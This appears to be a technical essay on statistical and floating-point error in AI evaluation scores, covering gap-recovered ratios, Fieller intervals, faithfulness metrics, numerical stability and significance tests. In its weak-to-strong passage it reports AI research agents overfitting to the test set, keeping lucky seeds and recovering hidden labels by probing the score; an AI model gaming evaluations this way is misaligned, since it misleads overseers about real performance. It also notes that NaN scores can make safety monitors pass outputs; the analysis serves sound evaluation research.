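For R = 0.5 and s = 1 point, the square root is about 1.22, so the standard error is 0.31 for a 4-point gap and 0.06 for a 20-point gap. A PGR of 0.5 is 1.6 standard errors above zero with the 4-point gap and about 8 with the 20-point gap.

The floor appears in both the numerator and the divisor, so the errors in the two are correlated. If the measured floor is a point too low, the student's gain and the gap are both a point too large, and the two errors partly cancel in the ratio. Treating the numerator and divisor as independent would give a standard error of (s / D) × √(2 + 2R²), which is too large whenever R is positive. At R = 1, it is about 41% too large.

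A score can easily be off by 1 point. At 70% accuracy, even a test with about 2,100 questions still has a standard error of 1 point from the choice of questions, and differences between training runs add more. Rounding in BF16 can add an error of similar size, as Yuan and colleagues found on MATH500.

An error that shifts all three scores equally cancels in the formula for δR. Testing the three models on the same questions therefore helps, because an unusually hard set lowers all three scores. Using the same serving configuration for all three models also keeps differences between setups from biasing the ratio.

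### Why Fieller's interval can be infinite

The approximation is linear in the divisor's error, so it fails when that error is large compared with the gap. Suppose a student gains 2 points out of a 4-point gap, for a PGR of 0.5. If the true ceiling is 2 points higher than measured, the correct PGR is 0.33, and if it is 2 points lower, the correct PGR is 1. The linear approximation predicts a change of 0.25 in either direction.

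Fieller's interval, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids this problem by testing possible values of the ratio without dividing. If r is the true PGR, then (S − W) − r(C − W) should be zero apart from noise. Collecting the terms gives S − rC − (1 − r)W, so the 95% interval contains every r for which

|(S − W) − r(C − W)| ≤ 1.96 × s × √(1 + r² + (1 − r)²)

When s = 1 point and half of the gap is recovered, the interval for a 20-point gap is 0.38 to 0.62, which matches the approximation. For a 4-point gap, the interval is −0.33 to 1.33, wider than the approximation of −0.10 to 1.10.

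As r becomes very large, the left side grows in proportion to the gap and the right side in proportion to 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. If the measured gap is smaller than 2.77s, the right side eventually exceeds the left, and arbitrarily large values of r pass the test. This is also the condition under which the gap does not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

Suppose the gap is 2 points and s is still 1 point. If the student gained 1 point, every ratio passes, so the interval is the whole number line. If it gained 6 points, the interval excludes only the values between about −5.8 and 1.3. The student has clearly beaten its teacher, but the ceiling could be slightly above or below the floor, so the ratio could be a large positive or a large negative number. The approximation always gives a finite interval, which hides that the data do not determine the ratio.

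### Claude agents and human researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used PGR to test whether AI agents can do alignment research. The Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. In the main task, the trained model chose the better of two chat responses. Half of the test benchmarks came from the same sources as the training data and half from new ones.

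Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, gave more weight to examples on which the weak labels agreed with a probe trained without labels, then combined the predictions of 16 training runs.

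Wen and colleagues say they chose the two models partly because the performance gap between them was substantial. They do not report the floor, the ceiling or the number of training runs behind the two main scores. They graph standard errors for the human-tuned methods but give no interval for 0.97. Readers therefore cannot calculate the uncertainty, but they can work out how wide the gap had to be.

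Both scores come from the same task and models, so they presumably share a floor and a ceiling. If so, an error in the divisor cannot change which score is higher, provided the gap is positive. The two students' accuracies differ by 0.74 of the gap (0.97 − 0.23), and this difference has a standard error of √2 × s. The table uses Fieller's method for the intervals, with an assumed s of 1 point.

| Gap (points) | 95% interval for 0.23 | 95% interval for 0.97 | Difference between students (points) | Difference in standard errors |
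|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.93 to 0.89 | 0.36 to 2.45 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 0.72 to 1.30 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.84 to 1.12 | 14.8 | 10.5 |

Even a 4-point gap would be just wide enough to separate the students. Their intervals in that row overlap because both include the uncertainty in the shared floor and ceiling, which matters much less when comparing the students with each other. The actual gap was probably wider than 4 points, since researchers call it substantial and the strong model has eight times as many parameters as the weak one, so it probably supports the claim that the agents' method scored higher. The exact value of 0.97 is less certain, because even with a 20-point gap, the data would be compatible with a student that recovered 85% of the gap or slightly exceeded the ceiling.

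A more serious concern is that the agents reached their best score by submitting predictions as often as they liked and seeing the PGR each time, so, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test set became a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

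As with the best-of-ten circuits, picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, and a narrow gap makes this worse. Suppose 150 students are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top scorer will be about 2.6 points above the average. This adds 0.13 to the PGR if the gap is 20 points, but 0.66 if the gap is 4 points, which would raise a PGR of 0.23 to 0.89 without a better method. A gap wide enough for comparing two students may therefore be too narrow for picking the best of many.

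Results on other tasks make luck an unlikely explanation for the whole improvement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same experiment, reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, which is still twice the human baseline. The researchers let the settings change for the new tasks, but not the method. A method that scored well on the chat data only because of lucky seeds would have had no advantage on mathematics. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Each task has its own floor and ceiling, so these figures do not show which task the student gained the most points on.

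The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The 0.5-point gain can't be converted to PGR without the gap between the two models. It would be a PGR of 0.5 if the gap were 1 point, or 0.05 if the gap were 10 points.

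Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the base model, whose preferences between responses were too weak to correct wrong labels. They tried only one simple way of eliciting those preferences. The trial shows no reliable gain from this method in this setup, but it is too limited to show that the agents' other methods would fail on large models.

### Divisors fixed by design

Some scores of the same form avoid a noisy divisor because the test's design determines its value. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. They corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

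adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance accuracy is 1/K for a question with K options, so the divisor, 1 − 1/K, is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question and 0.75 for one with four options. Correcting for chance multiplies the standard error by 2 or 1.33, regardless of how the models perform.

A score can be imprecise even when its divisor is fixed. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer it. Claude Opus 4.5's adjusted score was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.21. The uncertainty came from the measured agreement, and more test questions would reduce it.

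The assumed chance level can also be wrong. If "none of the above" is always the last option, a model that always picks the last option will give the same answer every time without understanding the question.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, use a score with one fixed and one measured end. In this follow-up to the first experiment, Claude agents trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception. For each safety benchmark, the score was

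closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The best possible score is fixed at 1, and the baseline is the untrained model's measured score. The approximate standard error is s / (1 − baseline) × √(1 + (1 − R)²), where R is now the fraction of the gap closed. If a method closes half the gap and s is 1 percentage point, the standard error is 0.02 for a baseline of 50% but 0.22 for a baseline of 95%. The ratio is therefore unreliable on benchmarks where the untrained model already scores close to 1.

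The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. This rewards methods that improve every benchmark, but it is sensitive to errors in a fraction near zero. For fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the mean is 0.26. If the last fraction falls to 0.01, the mean drops to 0.15, and if it falls to 0, the mean is 0.

The follow-up handles selection better than the first experiment. The researchers state that the agents' best result is biased upward because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. They used a benchmark hidden from the agents to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, then tested the chosen methods in simulated conversations that played no part in the choice. The methods outperformed the untrained models in almost all of these tests.

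### Normalized chain-of-thought scores

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Reading it helps a safety monitor only if the model's answer depends on it. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed asking each question with and without a chain of thought and counting how often the answers match. They treated frequent matches as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, because the model apparently did not need the reasoning. Among the models they tested, the match rate was lowest at 13 billion parameters and higher for both smaller and larger models.

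Bentham, Stringham and Marasović found in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) that a weak model can get a high score by favoring one answer letter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave the same answer to both versions of a question 99.8% of the time, although its accuracy was about 25%. When the two versions listed the options in different orders, the rate fell to 23.0%. For Llama 2 70B, it fell only from 76.8% to 75.2%.

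To correct for letter preferences, they divided the rate by a second one:

normalized score = rate of matching answers / rate of matching letters after shuffling the options

The model answers without a chain of thought in both runs used for the divisor. This divisor is an estimate, but it is seldom close to zero. A model that chooses among four options and has no letter preference will pick the same letter about 25% of the time after a random shuffle. With 500 questions, that rate has a standard error of 1.9 points, or about 8% of its value. A 4-point PGR gap has a standard error of 35% of its value if each model's score has a standard error of 1 point.

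The difficulty is what the normalized score measures. The table works out three idealized cases with four options.

| Model | Matching answers | Matching letters after shuffling | Normalized score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 | 25% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Always correct | 100% | 25% | 4 | 100% |

In each case, the normalized score is four times the accuracy. Bentham and colleagues found a similar but less exact relationship in real models. A linear fit on accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score and 74% of the variation in the normalized one. They concluded that the rate of matching answers is a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

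The division does not seem to create this relationship, since accuracy explained 86% of the variation when Bentham and colleagues listed the options in different orders and did not divide. With different orders, a preference for certain letters no longer produces matches, so two answers agree mostly because both are correct.

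## What numerical analysts recommend: checking and reporting a computation

Numerical analysts have studied rounding error since the first electronic computers. Their methods can show before a run whether a number format has enough digits for a particular score, and afterwards how many of the computed digits to trust.

### Forward error, backward error and condition number

The forward error of a result is its distance from the correct answer, usually expressed as a fraction of that answer. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the result exactly right. If a program computes √2 as 1.4, the forward error is about 1%, because the correct value is about 1.414. The backward error is 2%, because 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, which is 2% below 2.

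The condition number measures how strongly a problem magnifies a small relative change in its input. It is 1/2 for a square root, which is why an input error of 2% corresponds to an output error of 1%. Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, gives the general rule of thumb:

forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

If the backward error is no larger than the uncertainty already in the data, the result is as good as anyone can expect.

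Stability is a property of the algorithm, as Higham explains in *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020), whereas the condition number is a property of the problem. An algorithm is forward stable if its relative error is never much more than the condition number times the unit roundoff, u.

The KL divergence between two exponential distributions shows the difference. If their rates differ by a factor of 1 + x, the condition number with respect to that factor is about 2/x, or 20,000 when x is 0.0001. A forward-stable algorithm in FP32 would therefore have an error of roughly 20,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.1%. The textbook formula returns zero, an error of 100%, so most of the error comes from the formula, not the problem.

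### Predicting when a difference is unreliable

Suppose two numbers a and b have small relative errors Δa and Δb. UCLA's *Algorithm stability*, a set of lecture slides, gives the relative error of their difference as

|aΔa − bΔb| / |a − b|

In the worst case the two errors push the difference the same way, so

condition number of a − b = (|a| + |b|) / |a − b|

For logits of 20.30 and 20.20, the condition number is 40.5/0.1, or 405. About one digit of accuracy is lost for each factor of ten in the condition number, according to the lecture notes *Principles of backward error analysis*. The computation therefore loses between two and three digits, nearly all that BF16 has.

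The table shows the formula applied to two logits near 20, with the unit roundoffs listed in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019).

| Format | Unit roundoff | Worst-case error in a difference of 0.1 | Smallest difference accurate to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0039 | 156% | 1.6 |
| FP16 | 0.00049 | 20% | 0.2 |
| FP32 | 0.00000006 | 0.002% | 0.00002 |

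These figures cover only the rounding of the finished logits. An evaluator can include errors from inside the network by using the measured error of the logits instead of the unit roundoff. Wu and Xu found that the largest BF16 error across the vocabulary averaged about 0.26. If both logits were off by that much in opposite directions, only differences above about 5 would be accurate to within 10%.

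When a score divides one difference by another, the relative errors of the two differences add in the worst case. In the earlier faithfulness example, the condition numbers are 270 for the circuit's difference of 0.15 and 405 for the model's difference of 0.10. Their sum, 675, gives a predicted error of over 250% in BF16 and 0.004% in FP32. The prediction is only approximate when errors are this large, but it is enough to rule out BF16 before anyone runs the experiment.

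The same reasoning applies to longer sums. Their condition number is the sum of the terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the result. For the four activations in the example of interference between merged models, this is 41/0.01, or 4,100. BF16 rounding could therefore produce an error up to 16 times the true value, and the error in the example was about 5 times the true value.

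### Choosing a stable formula before adding precision

A large condition number does no harm if the inputs are exact, because there is no error to magnify. Goldberg therefore distinguishes benign cancellation, which occurs when subtracting exact numbers, from catastrophic cancellation, which occurs when the numbers already contain rounding errors. Rearranging a formula can sometimes replace catastrophic cancellation with benign cancellation. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant digits, 3.34² − 3.33² becomes 11.2 − 11.1, or 0.1, but the correct answer is 0.0667. The equivalent formula (3.34 − 3.33) × (3.34 + 3.33) becomes 0.01 × 6.67, which is exactly 0.0667.

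William Kahan, a principal designer of the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic, goes further. Kahan (2006), in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?*, argues that neither cancellation nor a small divisor need be a sign of trouble. One of his examples is the function

T(z) = (eᶻ − 1) / z

which is very close to 1 when z is tiny. In FP32, if z is 10⁻⁷, eᶻ rounds to about 1.000000119. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 10⁻⁷ gives 1.19, an error of 19%. For much smaller values of z, eᶻ rounds to 1 and the result is 0.

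Kahan's remedy is to divide by the logarithm of the rounded eᶻ instead of by z. The numerator and the divisor then contain the same rounding error, which cancels. The result is correct to about seven digits, even though the new formula still subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides by a tiny one. A small divisor in a ratio score is likewise less harmful if its error matches the numerator's. In PGR the errors partly match, because the numerator and the divisor subtract the same floor.

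Kahan says that more precision usually reduces rounding errors, but he contrived a test in which it did not help. The test, built around T(z), should return 1 for every whole number from 1 to 9,999. The first formula returned 0 for 9,996 of them in FP32 and for all 9,999 in FP64, because the test's values of z shrank as the precision increased.

Yang and colleagues provide more systematic evidence from tests of KL formulas. For pairs of normal distributions in FP32, many chosen to be very close together, the standard formula gave significantly wrong values in 82% of cases. Running the same formula in FP64 reduced this to 14%, and a rearranged formula in FP32 reduced it to zero. Across all the distributions they tested, rearranging the formulas without changing the format removed more than 97% of the significant errors.

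Softmax also has several formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic. Blanchard and colleagues compared three:

- basic: exp(xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ)
- shifted: the same formula after subtracting the largest logit from every logit
- division-free: exp(xⱼ − log Σᵢ exp(xᵢ))

One test simulated FP16 arithmetic on 2,500 sets of ten logits from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The basic method overflowed on 475 sets, because in FP16 the exponential of anything above about 11 is too large to store. The shifted method never overflowed and was about as accurate as the basic one on the other sets.

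The division-free formula was usually less accurate because it rounds the logarithm of the sum before taking an exponential, so an absolute error in the exponent becomes a relative error in the probability. In BF16, rounding a logarithm near 20 can change it by 0.0625, which would change every probability by about 6%. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend the shifted formula.

They also recommend the library function log1p, which computes log(1 + s) without first rounding 1 + s. The loss on a correctly predicted token is log(1 + s), where s is the sum of the other tokens' exponentials after the shift. If s is 0.0001, 1 + s rounds to 1 in FP16 and the computed loss is 0, but log1p returns about 0.0001.

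A large offset shared by all the logits makes softmax more sensitive to rounding. Blanchard and colleagues show that the condition number of softmax is at most the largest absolute value of any logit divided by the largest probability. With a top probability of 0.5, this bound is 40 for logits near 20 but over 2,000 for logits near 1,061, the median in Pythia-70M.

### Accumulating sums in a wider format

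Adding 1 to a BF16 total a thousand times gives 256. The next BF16 value above 256 is 258, so 257 rounds back to 256 and the total stops growing. An FP32 running total would reach 1,000 exactly, even if every term were in BF16.

Computer designers recognized the value of keeping a running total in higher precision long ago. Higham (2017) notes in *A Multiprecision World* that until the 1970s, many computers could add up products at twice their normal precision without taking extra time. Most of the GPU kernels that Zhu and colleagues examined likewise do their arithmetic in FP32.

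A wider total matters more as the number of terms, n, grows. The worst-case error of a simple sum of positive terms is roughly n × u, a bound that guarantees no accuracy beyond about 2,048 terms in FP16 or 256 in BF16. If rounding errors are independent and have no preferred direction, a small multiple of √n × u is a more realistic estimate. For a softmax over 150,000 tokens, √n × u is about 150% in BF16 and 0.002% in FP32.

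If no wider format is available, a program can use compensated summation. After each addition, it calculates the digits lost to rounding, saves them in a second variable and includes them in the next addition. Kahan used this method to add more than 60 million terms of a series and got 9240.000000000000.

A compiler can remove the correction if it simplifies the code as if arithmetic were exact, because the lost digits would then always be zero. The simplified program returned 9240.000001147523. Each step was nearly 10% faster, but the program took 17.8 seconds instead of 13.7 because the total stopped changing after 87 million terms rather than 62 million.

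### Comparing with a higher-precision reference

Error can grow through many steps that each look harmless, so inspecting the final formula is not enough. Kahan gives the example of taking the square root of a number 128 times and then squaring the result 128 times, which should return the original number. In FP64, the answer is 0 for every starting number between 0 and 1, and 1 for every number above 1. The calculation has no subtraction or division, but each squaring doubles the relative error, so 128 squarings multiply it by 2¹²⁸, or about 10³⁸. According to Kahan, most calculations that fail because of rounding are more like this one than like a simple cancellation. The error in Qwen3-14B, which grows roughly exponentially with depth, is a milder case of the same problem.

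The most direct check is to repeat the whole computation at higher precision. Blanchard and colleagues did this on a small scale, using FP32 results to measure the error in FP16 and BF16 results. Both runs should start from the same stored inputs. Otherwise, the comparison also includes the error from rounding the inputs, which may be worth measuring, but in a separate test.

Agreement between two precisions is strong evidence, though Kahan shows that it can mislead. He adapted a sequence that Jean-Michel Muller devised around 1980:

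xₙ₊₁ = 108 − (815 − 1500/xₙ₋₁) / xₙ, starting from 4 and 4.25

The exact sequence approaches 5, but when Kahan computed it with 53 and with 64 significant bits, both runs converged to 100. A rounding error introduces a tiny component of a different solution, and this component grows 20 times faster at each step than the correct one. Computing the 80th term safely would take roughly 350 bits.

The two runs did disagree at the 17th step, where one gave 15.4 and the other 100.1. The correct value was 4.9997. Comparing intermediate results, such as the activations after each layer, can therefore reveal a problem that comparing only the final results would miss.

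A reference also needs checking, as in Lee's test of whether adding small noise changed the FP32 gradients. For short formulas, interval arithmetic can give a guarantee by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound and carrying both through the calculation. Yang and colleagues used it to enclose each exact KL so tightly that only one correctly rounded answer was possible. In long calculations, simple interval arithmetic tends to produce bounds too wide to be useful, so it is unlikely to work for an entire language model.

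### Perturbing the rounding

A less demanding test repeats the computation at the same precision but changes how the computer rounds. Only the digits that stay the same are likely to be reliable.

Kahan prefers to rerun the program with every operation rounded down, then with every operation rounded up, and compare the results with those from normal rounding. In a case study, he compared three programs that calculate the angle between two stars. In millions of tests, the programs almost always agreed to at least six digits, but they differed badly on a few. For one pair of stars, the first program gave 0 and the other two gave 0.00024. Changing the rounding direction showed that two of the programs were highly sensitive to rounding on such inputs and should be distrusted. The third seemed stable, though the test did not prove it correct.

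Stochastic arithmetic makes the perturbation random. In the CESTAC method, which dates from the 1970s, each operation rounds up or down with equal probability. Monte Carlo arithmetic is a related method that adds small random errors to the inputs or results of each operation. Researchers run the program several times and estimate the number of reliable digits from the spread:

significant digits ≈ log₁₀(|mean| / standard deviation)

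Suppose three runs give a logit difference of 0.1031, 0.1024 and 0.1040. The mean is 0.1032 and the standard deviation is 0.0008, so the result has about 2.1 significant digits. CESTAC allows for the small number of runs by using a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which lowers the estimate to 1.7.

This estimate assumes that many small errors combine into something close to a normal distribution. Kahan objects that one or two rounding errors often dominate. He tested ProSolveur, a program that used three random samples, by giving it the same pair of equations three times with different variable names. The correct value of the first unknown was 12,582,909. ProSolveur reported 1.3 × 10⁷, then 1.2 × 10⁷, then 12,509,611. The last answer was wrong by 0.6%, yet the program displayed it to eight digits.

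Only two rounding errors mattered in that calculation, and each could take only two values. The chance that three runs all round one of them the same way is 1/4, so the chance for both is 1/16. When that happens, the runs agree almost perfectly and the method gives a high estimate of accuracy. Comparing repeated runs of greedy decoding has the same weakness. If an early near-tie between two tokens determines the rest of a response, and each token is equally likely to be chosen, three runs will agree a quarter of the time.

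Kahan also notes that random rounding can break programs that correct their own rounding errors, such as compensated summation. It is also slow and needs many repetitions. A few matching runs are therefore not proof of accuracy. Runs that disagree are still worth attention, since a large spread is a clear warning unless the random rounding itself broke the program.

Similarly, Kahan trusts a test that perturbs the inputs only if an analysis has already proved that the program's rounding errors act like small changes to its inputs. Zhu's noise floor for merged models shows the danger, because perturbing the stored activations missed the larger error from rounding the weights.

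Evaluators usually cannot change the rounding mode of existing GPU kernels, because it is part of each instruction. Rerunning the evaluation with a different batch size or number of GPUs is a rough substitute, but it does not reveal errors that all the runs share.

### Reproducible summation

Batch-invariant kernels make a sum repeatable by fixing the order of addition. *Fast Reproducible Floating-Point Summation* (Demmel and Nguyen, 2013) describes a method that gives the same result in any order. The method finds the largest term, which doesn't depend on the order. It uses this term and the number of terms to choose a grid coarse enough for the computer to add multiples of the grid step without rounding. It then rounds every term to the grid and adds the results. Because each addition is exact, any order and any number of processors give the same bits.

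The answer may still be inaccurate. Suppose the grid step is 1 and a list contains one term of 1,000 and a thousand terms of 0.4. Each 0.4 rounds to 0, so the total is always 1,000, although the correct sum is 1,400. Demmel and Nguyen reduce this error by collecting the remainders on one or more finer grids. But the error depends on the size of the largest term, so it can still be large relative to the total when positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

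Reproducible sums would not by themselves make a language model's output identical on all hardware. Softmax also needs exponentials, and *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a chapter of Higham's textbook, points out that the IEEE standard of 1985 does not specify how to compute them. Two systems that add in the same way could therefore still compute different values of eˣ.

Results can differ in their last digits and still be equally accurate. Yang and colleagues found that 27% of PyTorch's FP32 KL values differed between a CPU and an A100 GPU, but the share of significantly wrong values differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reproducibility helps researchers find bugs and check one another's work, but they still need a reference to measure accuracy.

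### What to record

Numerical analysts explain why these details matter, but the works above contain no reporting checklist for language models. The table combines their advice with details that can change results, according to recent machine-learning papers.

| What to record | Why it matters | Where the advice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Formats of the weights, activations and any recurrent state | Each stored value may lose digits, sometimes with a bias | Machine learning: Zhu and colleagues, Weng and colleagues |
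| Formats of the arithmetic and of running totals, including modes such as TF32 | They can differ from the format of the weights | Both: Higham on totals, Zhang and Chu on TF32 |
| Where the software rounds the logits | Later steps cannot restore the lost digits | Machine learning: Yang and colleagues, the retrieval study |
| Formula or library function for the final score | Equivalent formulas can differ in accuracy | Numerical analysis: Blanchard and colleagues, Kahan |
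| GPU type and number, batch size, and how the GPUs share the model | They affect the order of addition | Machine learning: Yuan and colleagues, Thinking Machines |
| Software versions, compiler options and kernel settings | They can change or remove steps in the arithmetic | Both: Kahan on compilers, Qi and colleagues on kernels |
| Tie rule and number of ties | List order can raise or lower a score | Machine learning: the retrieval study |
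| Number of infinite and NaN values | The program may continue without a warning | Both: *Floating Point Arithmetic*, Khatri |
| Error against a reference, and how the researchers computed the reference | It shows whether the other details mattered | Numerical analysis: Blanchard and colleagues, Kahan |

NaN values need particular care in safety monitors. Under the IEEE standard, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any number, so the test "score ≥ threshold" is false when the score is NaN. A monitor that raises an alarm only when this test is true would treat a NaN score as safe.

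Evaluators should measure the error in the reported score as well as in the logits. With a condition number of 405, a logit error of 0.01% could change a logit difference by 4%, and whether that matters depends on the claim. For example, an evaluator could report that a circuit's faithfulness was 0.62 in BF16 and 0.58 in FP32 on the same prompts. A reader could then see that the circuit recovers more than half of the effect in both formats, but that rounding could reverse a comparison with another circuit that scored 0.60.

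## Testing for real differences: statistics for flips, ties and repeated runs

A significance test estimates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Most tests of benchmark scores account only for random variation in the choice of prompts, so an effect of the hardware or number format can be mistaken for a real difference between models.

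### McNemar's test on 15 flips

Suppose a laboratory gives a model the same 1,000 harmful requests before and after an update. The old model refuses 900. The updated model complies with 12 of those 900 and refuses 3 requests that the old model complied with, so it refuses 891 in total.

If the two runs had used different prompts, the drop of 0.9 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.4 points and would mean little. But they used the same prompts, and 985 of the verdicts did not change. McNemar's test, published in 1947, looks only at the verdicts that did. If the update had no overall effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In the exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to compare language models, the number of flips in one direction therefore follows a binomial distribution. The chance of 12 or more out of 15 is

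(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ = 0.0176

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.035. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the one-sided value, here 0.018, for detecting deterioration. Using the one-sided value is legitimate only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the results.

The unchanged prompts do not affect the p-value, but they show how small the effect is. The standard error of the net change is approximately the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of prompts, which here is √15 / 1,000, or 0.39 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop is therefore 0.1 to 1.7 points.

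The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request tend to flip together, so they provide less evidence than ten separate requests. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a larger standard error for such clusters.

### How an artifact becomes significant

A p-value of 0.035 is evidence that the two runs differ on prompts like these, but not that the update caused the difference. If the laboratory also changed the GPU or the batch size, that change could be responsible instead.

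In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) found many statistically significant differences without changing the model. They ran three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in five software frameworks, using greedy decoding on one type of GPU, and applied paired tests to 11 metrics per model. Compared with the basic Hugging Face code, vLLM gave significantly different results in 10 of 33 comparisons and Ollama in 20. Ollama used converted weights and its own prompt handling, so its differences may have had causes other than rounding.

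All 10 of vLLM's significant differences came from one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Masoudian and colleagues attribute these differences to vLLM's kernels, but an unnoticed difference in settings is at least as plausible, because vLLM barely changed the other two models' scores and ordinary rounding errors tend to cause flips in both directions. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

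Using one run per condition creates a similar problem. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared training runs of the same network that differed only in their random seed. For one of two designs, the loss differed by 0.013 between two runs (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021). The two trained networks really did differ, but a researcher who trained each design only once could mistake such a difference for an effect of the design.

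Counting identical reruns as new evidence makes a p-value meaninglessly small. If the laboratory repeated both runs three times on a deterministic system and pooled the results, it would have 36 flips one way and 9 the other. McNemar's test would give p = 0.00007, although the repeats added no information. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a standardized effect size above 30 (0.8 usually counts as large) from three runs per condition. The paper warns against interpreting this figure in the usual way, because the runs differed only through nondeterminism in the server, and suggests testing the 5,000 individual items instead.

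Testing many metrics raises the chance of a false positive. With 33 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³³, or 82%. Masoudian and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/M. The first k results count as significant. With 33 tests, a p-value of 0.035 would count as significant only if at least 24 of the 33 were 0.05 or less. All 30 significant results for vLLM and Ollama had passed this correction, but it only limits false positives due to chance and does not remove the effect of a changed configuration.

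### Same-model comparisons

Comparing the same model's results across two setups measures the effect of the setup alone. If a laboratory tested its old model in setup A and its new model in setup B, it can also run the old model in setup B.

| Comparison | Refusal to compliance | Compliance to refusal | Net change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model in A, new model in B | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0.035 |
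| Old model in A, old model in B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.039 |
| Old model in B, new model in B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |

In this invented example, the setup accounts for 8 of the 9 lost refusals, and McNemar's test gives a significant difference between setups even for the unchanged model. Net changes always add up in this way, so subtracting the same-model result is equivalent to comparing both models in the same setup. The flip counts do not add up, because two prompts flipped with the setup and flipped back with the update, so the last two rows contain 19 flips in total and the first only 15.

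Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured such baselines for two models that choose one option from a fixed list. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed.

| Change | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
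| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving software, BF16 | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel for the recurrent layers | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The effect of 4-bit compression clearly exceeds every baseline. One 8-bit version changed 21 decisions in the smaller model, close to the 20 that changed when the 4-bit version was restarted. But that 8-bit version ran in llama.cpp, where a restart changed nothing, so the right baseline depends on the software and the format.

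One repeat may not be enough to show how much runs vary. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger 4-bit model a third time, the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions. Comparing only the closest pair would have underestimated the variation more than fivefold. They recommend restarting the model several times and reporting the largest difference. The vLLM runs handled 16 requests at a time, so their restart figures also include the effects of any changes in how the server grouped requests.

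Zero flips do not prove a flip rate of zero. If n independent prompts produce no flips, the exact 95% interval for the flip rate runs from 0 to

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is 0.15% for 2,400 prompts.

Kübler and colleagues found more flips in written answers. On about 25,000 benchmark items, rerunning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed 1.31% of verdicts. Switching the serving software, the number of GPUs or the GPU type changed 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these changes significantly reduced accuracy.

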